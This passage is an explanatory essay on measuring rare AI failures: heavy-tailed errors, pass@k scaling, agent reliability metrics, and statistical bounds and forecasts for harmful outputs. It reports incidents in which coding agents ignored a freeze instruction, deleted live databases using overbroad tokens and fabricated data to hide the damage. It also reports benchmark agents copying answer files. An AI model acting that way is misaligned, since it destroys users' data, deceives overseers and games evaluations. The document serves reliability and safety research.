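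Changing the scale can also turn a light tail into a heavy one. Suppose errors follow Wang's formula with b = 1.1 and each extra point of severity means ten times as much harm. Errors one point more severe are then 12.6 times rarer, so harm follows a Pareto law with an index of 1.1 up to the top of the scale. If each point only doubles the harm, the index is 3.7, a much lighter tail. Wang's rubric describes each grade in words and doesn't specify how much harm it represents.

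The same difficulty arises with logits, because if they have an exponential tail, the odds s/(1 − s) have a Pareto tail. Zhou's correction shows that the original estimates were invalid, but not that the damage done by toxic text is light-tailed. To find out whether it is, researchers would have to measure the damage itself, for example in money lost or patients harmed.

Numerical forecasts come closer to this because their errors have no built-in maximum. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) asked 29 language models to forecast quantities such as prices, epidemics and the treasuries of countries in a strategy game. Claude Opus 4.6 received Brazilian price data from the hyperinflation of the late 1980s. Its response mentioned that a currency reform might stop the inflation, but its forecasts continued the trend, and its middle forecasts were about seven million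 times too high. Even if a million other forecasts were perfect, one such error would make the average relative error about 7.

Merrill and colleagues scored the same game forecasts in two ways. One score measured only how well a forecast predicted whether the quantity would pass a chosen level. The other grew without limit as the forecast moved away from the outcome. For the four quantities that could collapse during a game, the correlation between a model's general capability and its long-range accuracy was +0.50 by the first score and −0.50 by the second. More capable models detected rapid growth sooner and raised their high-end forecasts, so they missed by more when the growth stopped.

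To check this explanation, Merrill and colleagues simulated epidemics that grew exponentially before an intervention stopped them. More capable models again did worse, but they did better in a control where growth was linear before a similar fall. The researchers chose most of their real examples because growth had broken down, so the study does not establish how common such errors are. But the pattern also appeared in 35 seasons of US measles data that they had not selected for this reason. The study is evidence of enormous errors, but because the researchers did not estimate a tail index, it is not evidence that the errors follow a power law.

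### Power laws in the number of attempts

The clearest power laws concern how hard problems are for a model, not how severe its errors are. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially as k grows. But averaged over many problems, the failure rate often shrank only as a power of k. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, traced this to problems that the model almost never solves.

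Suppose that success probabilities p are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average of (1 − p)^k, the chance that k attempts all fail, is then 1/(k + 1), so 10% of problems remain unsolved after 9 attempts, 1% after 99 and 0.1% after 999. Each tenfold reduction in failures takes about ten times as many attempts. If every problem instead had a success probability of 0.5, ten attempts would leave only about 0.1% unsolved. When the probabilities are spread evenly, easy problems are solved quickly, and nearly all the remaining failures come from problems with tiny p.

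In general, suppose that the density of success probabilities near zero is approximately C × p^(r−1), for some positive r. For large k,

1 − pass@k ≈ C × Γ(r) × k^(−r)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse under mild conditions, so a power law in pass@k implies this pattern near zero. A smaller r means more near-impossible problems and a slower decline. The number of attempts needed to solve a randomly chosen problem then has a power-law tail with index r, and its mean is infinite if r is 1 or less, as it is in the evenly spread example.

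Schaeffer and colleagues found the pattern in Pythia models' results on 128 maths problems, and in attempts to make several leading models comply with 159 harmful requests. Llama 3 8B was an exception. Attackers eventually succeeded with every request, so none was nearly impossible, and the failure rate fell faster than any power law. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) states that, in general, failures fall faster than any power of k if the density of success probabilities vanishes fast enough near zero, for example like exp(−1/p).

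These power laws may partly reflect how people build and choose benchmarks. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that designers deliberately include problems of widely varying difficulty, and that researchers are more likely to notice data that produce a striking curve.

Later work has also questioned how well data can establish the power laws. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, point out that the usual method fits a line to estimates of pass@k as if they were independent, although they all come from the same attempts. The line can also fit an early trend rather than the final one. For example, if failures fall as 1/k + 0.01/√k, the first term is larger until k reaches 10,000, but the second determines the eventual power law.

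Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, proved a stricter limit. If an evaluator makes n attempts at each problem and records only how many problems had each number of successes, those counts do not in general determine pass@k for any k above n, even with more problems. With 64 attempts per problem, evenly spread success probabilities produce exactly the same counts as some finite set of probabilities. Yet as the number of attempts grows, the chance that they all fail eventually falls as a power law in the first case and exponentially in the second.

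They illustrated this with existing data from Llama-3-70B's 10,000 attempts at each of 128 maths problems. On average, 3.1% of problems would remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts. With 16 attempts per problem, an evaluator could have narrowed that share only to between 0.003% and 7.6%, even with unlimited similar problems. With 64 attempts, the range would have been 3.1% to 3.2%.

In a set of 127 easier maths problems, the model solved one problem 13 times in 10,000 attempts. That problem accounts for nearly all the failures left after 1,000 attempts, so the failure rate falls exponentially from there. The model never solved 87 of 140 programming problems. If its chance of solving any of these is exactly zero, the failure rate will eventually stop falling. On any finite set of problems, a power law can hold only over a limited range of attempts, until only the hardest problems are left.

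## What do pass rates miss when AI agents act on real systems?

An AI agent with access to a company's systems can do more harm than a wrong answer usually does, but a pass rate counts even a deleted database as one failed task. Agents have deleted real data several times since 2025. Researchers at Princeton University have developed measures of how consistently agents succeed and how badly they fail. These measures capture much that a pass rate leaves out, but they cap the weight given to severity, so a serious accident and a ruinous one can count the same.

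### Agents that deleted real data

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's AI coding agent. The agent ignored his instruction not to change any code, deleted a live database and made up data to cover the error, according to the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that the agent told Lemkin that restoring an earlier version would not work, but he recovered the data himself. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that such a deletion "should never be possible". The company began separating development databases from live ones automatically, and worked on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

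In April 2026, a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. Its founder, Crane, described the loss in a widely read post, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent had been working on a test environment, according to the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS*. The deletion took nine seconds and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

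According to the hosting company, Railway (Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*), the agent found an access token on the user's computer that was valid for the whole account, and used it to delete the storage volume as a step towards fixing something unrelated. Railway's website gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the API the agent used deleted data immediately. Tom's Hardware reported that Railway at first indicated it could not recover the data, then restored it, apparently in full. Railway also added the 48-hour delay to the API.

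Two other cases from 2026 seem to have ended worse, but they are less well documented. In *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я*, Antipov (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 mistook a live environment for a test one and destroyed a database, and that backups restored only part of it. The title quotes the agent's message, "The database is destroyed. It's my fault." Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent with access to a production server that reportedly wiped the show's finished season, losing months of editing work.

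### What incident reports can show

These reports show that capable agents can do severe damage during ordinary work. At PocketOS, the damage required a bad decision by the agent, a token that gave access to the whole account, and an interface that deleted without delay. If the same model sent the same command today, the customer would have two days to undo it. The severity of a failure therefore depends partly on the system around the model, which a test of the model alone cannot measure.

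Incident reports don't show how often such failures happen, because nobody knows how many tasks agents carry out. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a report by the security company Cyera, counted 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. The rate would be about one in 5,300 if those cases came from a million tasks, and about one in 5.3 million if they came from a billion. Aviation regulators can set a target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours because airlines log their flight hours.

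Rabanser and colleagues also point out that a failure rate describes a particular mix of tasks, but agents have no fixed mix. Agents can encounter arbitrary websites, tools and instructions, so a rate measured at one company may not apply at another.

Reports also tend to cover dramatic cases, so an agent that deletes a spare copy of a test database doesn't make the news. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* covered an agent that allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds, but neither figure measures what the files were worth. Early accounts can also overstate the loss. The OECD's entries, whose summaries are AI-generated, describe "permanent data loss" at Replit and "significant data loss" at PocketOS, although both customers got their data back. Other companies may not disclose their accidents. Nobody could estimate a tail index from cases collected this way.

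### Twelve measures of reliability

Controlled tests supply the missing denominator. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. They used 165 questions from GAIA, which require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. They also used 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, the simulated customer service benchmark, after dropping 24 that contained errors.

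According to the paper, each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, simulated tool failures, changed data formats, and asked agents to rate their confidence after each task. GPT-4o judged from the transcripts whether agents had broken any rules. The researchers used the results to calculate twelve metrics, each between 0 and 1, where higher is better.

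| Group | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome on each run; same kinds of action; same order of actions; similar time and cost |
| Robustness | Success despite tool failures; success despite changed data formats; success despite reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Confidence matches the success rate; confidence is higher on successes than on failures; Brier score, which reflects both |
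| Safety | Compliance with rules; severity of harm when an agent breaks them |

Outcome consistency depends on p̂, the share of runs in which an agent succeeds at a given task. For T tasks, it is

C = (1/T) × Σ (2p̂ − 1)²

A task contributes 1 if all five runs have the same result, 0.36 if they split four to one, and 0.04 if they split three to two. An earlier version of the formula overestimated the variance, so it gave 0 to every task with mixed results. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains the correction.

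An agent that always fails is perfectly consistent under this formula. On τ-bench, Claude 3 Haiku solved only 20.5% of tasks but had an outcome consistency of 0.761, according to Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* results page. GPT-5.2 solved 60.3%, but its outcome consistency was only slightly higher, at 0.795 (Princeton's *GPT-5.2* results page). Outcome consistency is therefore useful only alongside the pass rate.

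### Does reliability lag behind accuracy?

The study's main conclusion is that accuracy rose steadily over two years of model releases while reliability improved only slightly. Its overall reliability score averages the scores for consistency, predictability and robustness. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Across both benchmarks, accuracies listed on the tracker range from 16.7% to 80.0%, while reliability scores range only from 0.69 to 0.87.

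The reliability scores fall in a narrow range partly because of how they are calculated. Robustness makes up a third of the score and lies between 0.84 and 0.99 for all 15 agents in the tracker, which raises even the weakest agent's score. Within their narrow range, the reliability scores closely follow accuracy, with a correlation of 0.92 across the 15 agents.

Some of this correlation comes from the Brier score, the study's only measure of predictability. The score equals 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is the agent's confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If an agent always reports full confidence, its Brier score equals its accuracy. Such an agent would seem more predictable as it solved more tasks, even if it never learned to recognise its mistakes.

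Two results support the study's conclusion better than the overall score does. Outcome consistency has a correlation of only 0.43 with accuracy, and agents have not become noticeably better on GAIA at telling which of their answers are wrong. Users need agents to do this so they know which answers to check.

The researchers also found that some GAIA passes were undeserved. Agents could reach a file that contained the correct answers, and in many cases they went to a website that hosted a copy of the benchmark. A pass rate counts a copied answer as a success. The researchers have since blocked these routes.

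### How the study scores harm

An agent can also pass a task while breaking a rule. Suppose that an airline's agent changes the right booking but never checks the caller's identity. The final state of the database is correct, so τ-bench records a success. The study's compliance score would record a violation:

compliance = runs without a violation / all runs

harm score = 1 − average severity weight of the runs with a violation

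safety = 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm score)

The judge model rates each error from 0 to 10 to set its weight. Ratings from 1.5 to 5.5 get a weight of 0.25, those above 5.5 and up to 8 get 0.5, and higher ratings get 1. Only the worst violation in a run counts.

GPT-5.2 had a compliance score of 0.949 and a harm score of 0.375 on τ-bench, so its safety score was 1 − 0.051 × 0.625 = 0.968. For the average weight to be 0.625, between a quarter and a half of the runs with violations must have included one in the top class. The published figures for GPT-5.2 fit three attempts at each of the 26 tasks, not the five that the paper describes. That would mean only four of 78 runs had violations, and one or two of those four included one in the top class.

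Compliance ranged from 0.67 to 0.99 across the agents. Recent models broke rules much less often than older ones, and severe violations were rare. The most common violation on τ-bench was a wrong charge or refund. The paper calls harm scores "generally high", but ten of the 15 in the tracker are 0.50 or lower, so in those ten cases the average violation had a weight of at least 0.5.

A low harm score can be less alarming than it looks, because it excludes runs without violations. Suppose an agent commits ten minor violations and one severe one in 100 runs. Its harm score is 0.68 and its safety score is 0.965. If the agent stops committing the minor violations, its harm score falls to 0, even though its safety score rises to 0.99.

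### Why safety is not in the overall score

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall reliability score because averaging would hide rare, extreme violations. They give the example of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm in the other 1%, which would have a safety score of 0.99. If safety were a fourth, equally weighted part of the overall score, GPT-5.2's score on τ-bench would rise from 0.81 to 0.85, even though its few violations were severe. The researchers instead recommend treating safety as a hard constraint, so that good results elsewhere cannot make up for a decline in safety.

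This keeps a high safety score from improving the overall result, but the safety score is itself an average. It also has a maximum weight, so it can't reflect how bad the worst cases are. Suppose that one agent commits a minor violation in 4% of runs, each costing €10, and that another commits a severe violation in 1% of runs, each costing €1 million. Both have a safety score of 0.99:

1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99

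The first agent costs an average of 40 cents per run and the second €10,000. Under the weights, a severe violation counts four times as much as a minor one, but here it is 100,000 times as bad. The judge's instructions put data loss in the top class, so losing a day's bookings and losing a company's entire records can both have a weight of 1. The 0-to-4 scale for factual errors has the same limitation.

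A cap makes sense because a judge that reads a transcript usually can't tell what a database was worth or whether a backup exists, and without a cap, one wild guess could determine an agent's whole score. The paper also shows how many violations fell into each severity class, so a buyer can see how often severe violations occurred, though not how much damage they would have done.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that their metrics could have exposed the weakness in Replit's agent before its release. Tests of harm severity might have revealed a tendency to take irreversible actions, and tests with reworded instructions might have shown whether the agent would obey a ban on deleting the database. This is plausible, but nobody ran these tests on that agent beforehand. Neither benchmark includes a situation like the one at PocketOS, where an agent found a token that gave it access to a real company's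 account.

### Two agents with an 80% pass rate

Consistency matters even when every failure is equally severe. Two agents, Steady and Erratic, could each pass 80% of their attempts. Steady always solves the same 80% of tasks and never solves the rest, so its success probability on each task is either 1 or 0. Erratic has an 80% chance of solving any task on each attempt.

| | Steady | Erratic |
|---|---|---|
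| Pass rate | 80% | 80% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |
| pass^5 (all five attempts succeed) | 80% | 33% |
| pass@5 (at least one of five succeeds) | 80% | 99.97% |
| At least three of five attempts succeed | 80% | 94% |

Erratic's outcome consistency is (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36, and its pass^5 is 0.8⁵, or 33%. An evaluator who made only five attempts at each task would measure a consistency of about 0.49 on average, because Erratic would by luck pass about a third of the tasks all five times.

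A programmer with good automatic tests should prefer Erratic, because she can rerun it whenever the tests fail and it will need an average of 1.25 attempts per task. Steady would leave a fifth of her tasks unsolved no matter how many times she ran it. Erratic is also better for questions with a single right answer and no automatic check, because taking the majority of five answers raises its success rate to at least 94%.

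A payroll clerk who runs the same tasks every month and can't check every result should prefer Steady. She can try each task once on a copy of the data, leave Steady the ones it gets right, and do the others herself. With Erratic, each task would go wrong in about one month out of five, and she wouldn't know which.

The clerk's reasoning also applies when a failure could destroy data. Over 1,000 attempts at randomly chosen tasks, both agents fail about 200 times. But a trial on a copy of the system can reveal Steady's failures in advance, while Erratic can pass the trial and then fail on the live system. Running Erratic again helps only if the failed attempt did no damage. Princeton's *Key Findings* similarly distinguishes assistants whose work people review from agents that act unattended, and considers it unacceptable for unattended agents to fail unpredictably even 10% of the time.

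The two agents are equally good for a customer who contacts the airline once with a randomly chosen request. Each also completes 33% of jobs that consist of five different, randomly chosen tasks. Pass^5 doesn't measure this, because it describes repeating one task five times. If the user can check each task and attempt it up to five times, Erratic finishes the whole job 99.8% of the time, while Steady still finishes it only 33% of the time.

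Real agents fall between the two, and some are closer to Steady. GPT-5.2's outcome consistency on τ-bench fits a pattern in which all attempts at a task had the same result on 20 of the 26 tasks, again assuming three attempts at each. If all tasks had been equally hard for it, this would have happened on only about seven. Results varied more in an older τ-bench finding cited by *ReliabilityBench* (2026), where agents that succeeded on 60% of single attempts could have consistency as low as 25%.

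Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* also reports that agents usually repeat the same mistake when they retry, and that models from rival companies fail the same tasks in the same way. Toloka, which sells AI evaluation services, says failing agents tend to do too little. A missed refund is usually easier to fix than a deleted database, so most failures may be fairly mild, but rare accidents could still do most of the damage.

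Failures that look random may also have a cause the evaluator hasn't recorded. In *AgentWorld*, Agarwal, Das and colleagues (2026) simulated customers with different personalities and found that an agent's pass rate on the same task ranged from 50% to 100% depending on the customer. They ran only 19 simulations across five tasks, too few to establish a pattern. But if the effect is real, an agent that looks like Erratic could be failing with the same impatient customers every time.

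## How much testing bounds a rare failure, and can small samples forecast it?

Before a company gives an agent access to live data, it needs to know how often the agent makes a disastrous mistake. If the agent completes n independent test runs without one, the rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing a rate below 1 in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 clean runs. Researchers can learn more from fewer runs by extrapolating from near misses or by testing where failures are most likely. These methods did well in several experiments, but their estimates can be wrong by a factor of a thousand if real use includes a kind of input the tests missed.

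### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p on every run. The chance that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)^n, and the 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) = −2.996

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If the true failure rate were any higher, n runs without a failure would have less than a 5% chance of occurring. A bound of 1 in 100,000 takes exactly 299,572 such runs. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. At 95% confidence, a single failure during the test raises the 3 to 4.7, so the same bound takes about 474,000 runs.

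A tester can also use the rule to estimate what she is likely to miss. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had about 100,000 replies to grade from each of several OpenAI models. They noted that a behaviour with a true rate of 0.003% had a 95% chance of appearing at least once. A behaviour ten times rarer would have had only a 26% chance.

A clean record is less reassuring as a forecast of future failures. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) considered an observer who knows only that a program has run for t₀ hours without failing. In their Bayesian analysis, the probability that it runs for another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t), so it has a 50% chance of running for another t₀ hours without failing. If we count runs instead of hours, the same formula gives this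 observer a 97% probability of at least one failure in the next 10 million runs after 300,000 clean runs.

A service that handles a billion requests a day and fails on 1 in 100,000 of them fails 10,000 times a day. To show that it fails less than once a day, its owner would need 3 billion test runs without a failure, equal to three days of real use.

The rule bounds how often failures happen but not how much loss they cause. If losses follow a Pareto law with an index of 1.1, about a third of the average loss comes from events rarer than 1 in 300,000, which a test of that length would probably miss.

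### What the calculation assumes

The runs have to be independent draws from real use. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) collected 9,000 answers from each model, but to only 90 prompts. If all 9,000 answers had been safe, the average failure rate on those 90 prompts would be below 1 in 3,000. But there would be only 90 independent draws for generalising to new prompts, so as many as 1 in 30 new prompts could cause a failure every time.

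The tester also has to recognise failures. If her checker detects only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n. Errors in a benchmark's answer key cause a similar problem. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) describes how researchers set aside benchmarks on which models score about 95%, assuming that bad labels explain the remaining errors, although some may be real model failures. An answer key that is wrong on 1% of questions can't be used to measure a failure rate of 0.01%.

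Finally, test inputs have to be as varied as real ones and occur in the same proportions. A rate measured at one company may not apply at another, as Rabanser and colleagues noted about agents. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to convert one rate into the other.

### Why testing could not certify aircraft software

Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) applied this reasoning to the requirement that a flight system have at most a one-in-a-billion probability of failing during a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this requirement runs for 10 billion hours on average before it fails, so waiting for one failure would take an average of 1.14 million years with one copy and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

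Fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement doesn't save enough time. Butler and Finelli used data from a program whose failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and the 23rd would take an average of 340,000 years to cause a failure.

The wait is so long because testing tends to find the frequent bugs first, leaving the rare ones. In one project that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total testing time grew twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

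Running several independently written programs and taking a vote helps less than it seems, because different programs tend to fail on the same hard inputs. Suppose two programs each fail on 1 input in 1,000. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 1 input in a million. But if all the failures occur on the hardest 1% of inputs, where each program independently fails 10% of the time, both fail on 1 input in 10,000.

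Other evidence, such as a developer's past record, can add to confidence, but Littlewood and Strigini found that it rarely adds enough. After testing a program for 1,000 hours, someone can give it even odds of lasting a million hours only if they gave it nearly those odds before the test.

The limit this argument sets depends on the system. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system with one input a day could meet the requirement after 1.3 years of testing, if each test took a tenth of a second. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argued that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability… – 20 years on* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini noted that cheap computing had made much longer simulated tests possible. The main doubts are then whether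 the simulation is realistic and whether the checker can be trusted.

Language models are easy to test in parallel. At ten seconds per run, 1,000 copies of a model complete 300,000 runs in 50 minutes, but they would need nearly a year to bound the failure rate at one in a billion.

### Extrapolating from the most dangerous queries

Passing a test doesn't show how close a model came to failing. A model that refuses a harmful request may have had a 1% chance of complying or a one-in-a-billion chance, and both count as a pass. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore measured this chance, which they call the elicitation probability, for each query. Small chances can add up over many queries. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a bad output, the chance of at least one is 63%.

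Their method extrapolates the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test to a larger deployment:

1. Convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which has no upper or lower limit.
2. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
3. Extend the line to the top 1/n of queries, which gives a forecast of the highest probability among n deployed queries.

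The straight line comes from extreme value theory and corresponds to an exponential tail, the case ξ = 0 of the generalised Pareto curve. Jones and colleagues assume ξ = 0 rather than estimating it.

Suppose that 1% of queries have an elicitation probability of at least 10^−8, and 0.1% have one of at least 10^−6. The exponent shrinks in size by a quarter, from 8 to 6, as queries become ten times rarer. Under the method's assumption, it shrinks by another quarter with each further tenfold step. The highest probability is then forecast to be 10^−4.5, or about 1 in 32,000, among 10,000 queries, and 10^−3.375, or about 1 in 2,400, among 100,000.

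Jones and colleagues tested the method on 19 harmful topics. A language model wrote 100,000 queries on each. For four Claude models, they calculated the probability that each query would produce a particular harmful sentence. They compared their forecasts with a simpler baseline that fits a normal curve to all the scores, and so assumes that −log p is lognormal. The table shows the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 2 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of 100.

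| Test queries | Deployed queries | Extreme-value method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 2.15 | 2.10 |
| 100 | 50,000 | 2.20 | 2.25 |
| 100 | 90,000 | 1.33 | 2.77 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 1.29 | 2.03 |
| 1,000 | 50,000 | 1.37 | 2.26 |
| 1,000 | 90,000 | 1.21 | 2.51 |

Across all settings, the average error was 1.67 for the extreme-value method and 2.37 for the baseline, or factors of about 47 and 235. With only 100 test queries, the extreme-value method had little or no advantage for deployments of up to 50,000. Increasing the test to 1,000 queries cut its average error by 0.68 but the baseline's by only 0.08, because ordinary queries determine most of the baseline's curve whatever the test size. The fall in error at 90,000 is less reliable than it looks, because 100,000 queries per topic allowed only one test and one deployment of that size.

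The extreme-value method also underestimated the highest probability less often (34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline), so it was less likely to make the risk look smaller than it was. In forecasts of how many queries would exceed a given danger level, its average error was about 0.8, while the baseline's rose from 3.3 to 4.0 as the test grew.

Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of their forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten. This is another pass rate that hides large errors. If it covers the same forecasts as the average error of 1.67 orders of magnitude, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.4 orders on average, a factor of about 2,500.

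A smaller experiment came closer to real failures by sampling whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checking them for useful harmful information. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 50%. But in all the experiments on harmful topics, the test and deployment queries came from the same source, and Jones and colleagues left changes in the kind of query for later work.

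### A cluster the test missed

Suppose that, in the illustration above, 1 deployed query in 10,000 belongs to a second cluster, such as requests in a rare language, and that each of these has a 50% chance of producing a bad output. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of including none of them. If it includes none, the forecast for the highest probability of a bad output among 100,000 queries is still 1 in 2,400. But the deployment will contain about ten queries from the cluster, so the true highest probability is 1 in 2, about 1,200 times the forecast. The extrapolated curve also implies 0.003 bad outputs in the whole deployment, while the expected number is about five.

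If the test includes one query from the cluster, the forecast is too high instead of too low. With the other nine scores exactly on the original curve, the fitted line gives a highest probability of more than 99.9%. The true value is 50%, but the method forecasts either 0.04% or nearly 100% for the same system, depending on whether the test includes that one query.

The ten highest scores cannot reveal a cluster of failing queries that is absent from the test, however well they fit a line. By the rule of three, a test of 1,000 queries that includes none from such a cluster cannot rule out that it makes up 0.3% of use, and measuring each query's probability more precisely does not lower this limit. Anyone who forecasts a much lower failure rate from 1,000 queries is assuming that no such cluster exists.

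### Sampling from a less safe model

Jones and colleagues mostly relied on fixed sentences because measuring the chance of any harmful answer takes many samples. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduced the number of samples needed by using importance sampling in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They altered a copy of each model to give harmful answers more often, sampled answers from the copy, and corrected for the change.

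The copy comes from activation steering, which adds a fixed set of numbers to a model's internal activity as it writes. To estimate how often the original model gives a harmful answer to a query, they took k answers x from the copy and calculated

(1/k) × Σ h(x) × p(x)/q(x)

Here h(x) is 1 if a judge model labels the answer harmful and 0 otherwise, p(x) is the original model's probability of writing that answer, and q(x) is the copy's probability of writing it.

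For example, suppose only one answer is harmful, and the original gives it with probability 1 in 10,000 and the copy with probability 1 in 5. Among 500 answers from the copy, about 100 are harmful. Each counts as 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005 of a failure, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0005/500, or 1 in 10,000. The standard error is about 9% of the estimate. 500 answers from the original would most likely include no harmful ones.

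In tests on 313 harmful requests and five small open-weight models, 1,000 answers from the copy usually gave about the same estimate as 10,000 from the original. Angell and colleagues put the overall saving at 10 to 20 times. The tests also showed that checking one answer per request can miss harmful behavior. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next word, but when it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

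The correction works on average, but it can fail if the copy rarely gives some of the harmful answers that the original gives. Suppose that half of the original's harmful answers are of a kind that the copy writes only once in a million attempts. A sample of 500 answers from the copy will almost always miss them, and the estimate will be about half the true value. About once in 2,000 such samples, one of these answers will appear with a weight of 50, and the estimate will be about a thousand times too high. To reduce this risk, Angell and colleagues blended the copy's word probabilities with the original's, or switched back to the original after the first few words.

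Direct sampling can check only some of the published estimates. Some are as low as 5 in a trillion, but sampling 10,000 answers per request cannot reliably detect probabilities far below 1 in 10,000. The comparison also left out requests for which sampling found no harmful answer. The estimation method needs access to the model's weights, and any mistakes by the judge carry over into the estimate.

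Small changes in wording had large effects. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each request 25 times without trying to make it more persuasive. For one request, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from about 1 in a million to 19% in the worst version. A test with one wording per request can therefore miss most of the risk even if it covers every topic.

They then used 30% of the rephrased requests to predict the highest risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. This is a fairly easy test, because the random split almost certainly put versions of every request on both sides, and the second group was only 2.3 times as large as the first. The result shows that the method can predict risk for new wordings of familiar requests, but it is little evidence that the method works for new kinds of request.

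### Searching for the inputs that fail

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, used the same correction to choose inputs instead of outputs. They wanted to measure failure rates on school maths problems that models almost always solve. Ordinary sampling takes about 10 million runs to measure a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate.

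They used templates whose names and numbers vary, with about 100,000 versions each, and found that failures were far from random. In one template, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures involved the fraction 2/7. In another, 86% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's failures occurred when the ratio of sugar to water contained the number 1. The model took the 1 to mean one cup and converted it to teaspoons, which the problem didn't ask for.

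The cross-entropy method starts with problems drawn evenly from a template. After each of ten rounds, it makes the names and numbers that appeared in failures more likely in the next round. The final estimate weights each failure by the problem's original probability divided by its new one.

Suppose a number appears in 1 problem in 20 but in 82% of failures, and the new sample includes it in half of its problems. A failure with that number then gets a weight of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, and any other failure gets a weight of 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. The new sample reduces the number of runs needed by a factor of only about 2.4, because the remaining 18% of failures have the larger weight and cause most of the uncertainty.

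Kim and colleagues report their largest saving, a factor of 156, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template, where nearly all failures shared the same few values. The median saving across 17 combinations of model and template was much smaller, a factor of 4.6, with the most answers per problem and a tenth of the sample drawn evenly. The savings also depended on taking a majority vote among several answers to each problem, which removes random slips and leaves the systematic mistakes. For the same Gemini model and template, the saving fell from a factor of 156 with 16 answers per problem to 6% with 4.

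The method can separate models that a normal benchmark would show as equally good. With each final answer chosen by majority vote over 16 answers, gpt-oss-20b failed on 254 problems per million from one template, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B failed on 614. These rates cover evenly drawn versions of one problem, so they don't measure how often the models fail on the questions people ask.

The procedure can also neglect a second cluster of failures, because it learns only from the failures it has already found. To guard against this, Kim and colleagues drew between 10% and 50% of the final sample evenly from the whole template. At 10%, only n/10 of n runs may be able to find a neglected cluster, so the rule of three gives a bound of 30/n for that cluster, ten times the 3/n that ordinary testing would give.

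### Forecasts compared with real use

OpenAI has compared similar forecasts with how its models behaved after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed its last reply and had a newer model write a replacement. They then used a grading model to check the replacements for 20 kinds of bad behaviour, such as lying about tool use. After the newer model's release, they applied the same grader to its real conversations. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

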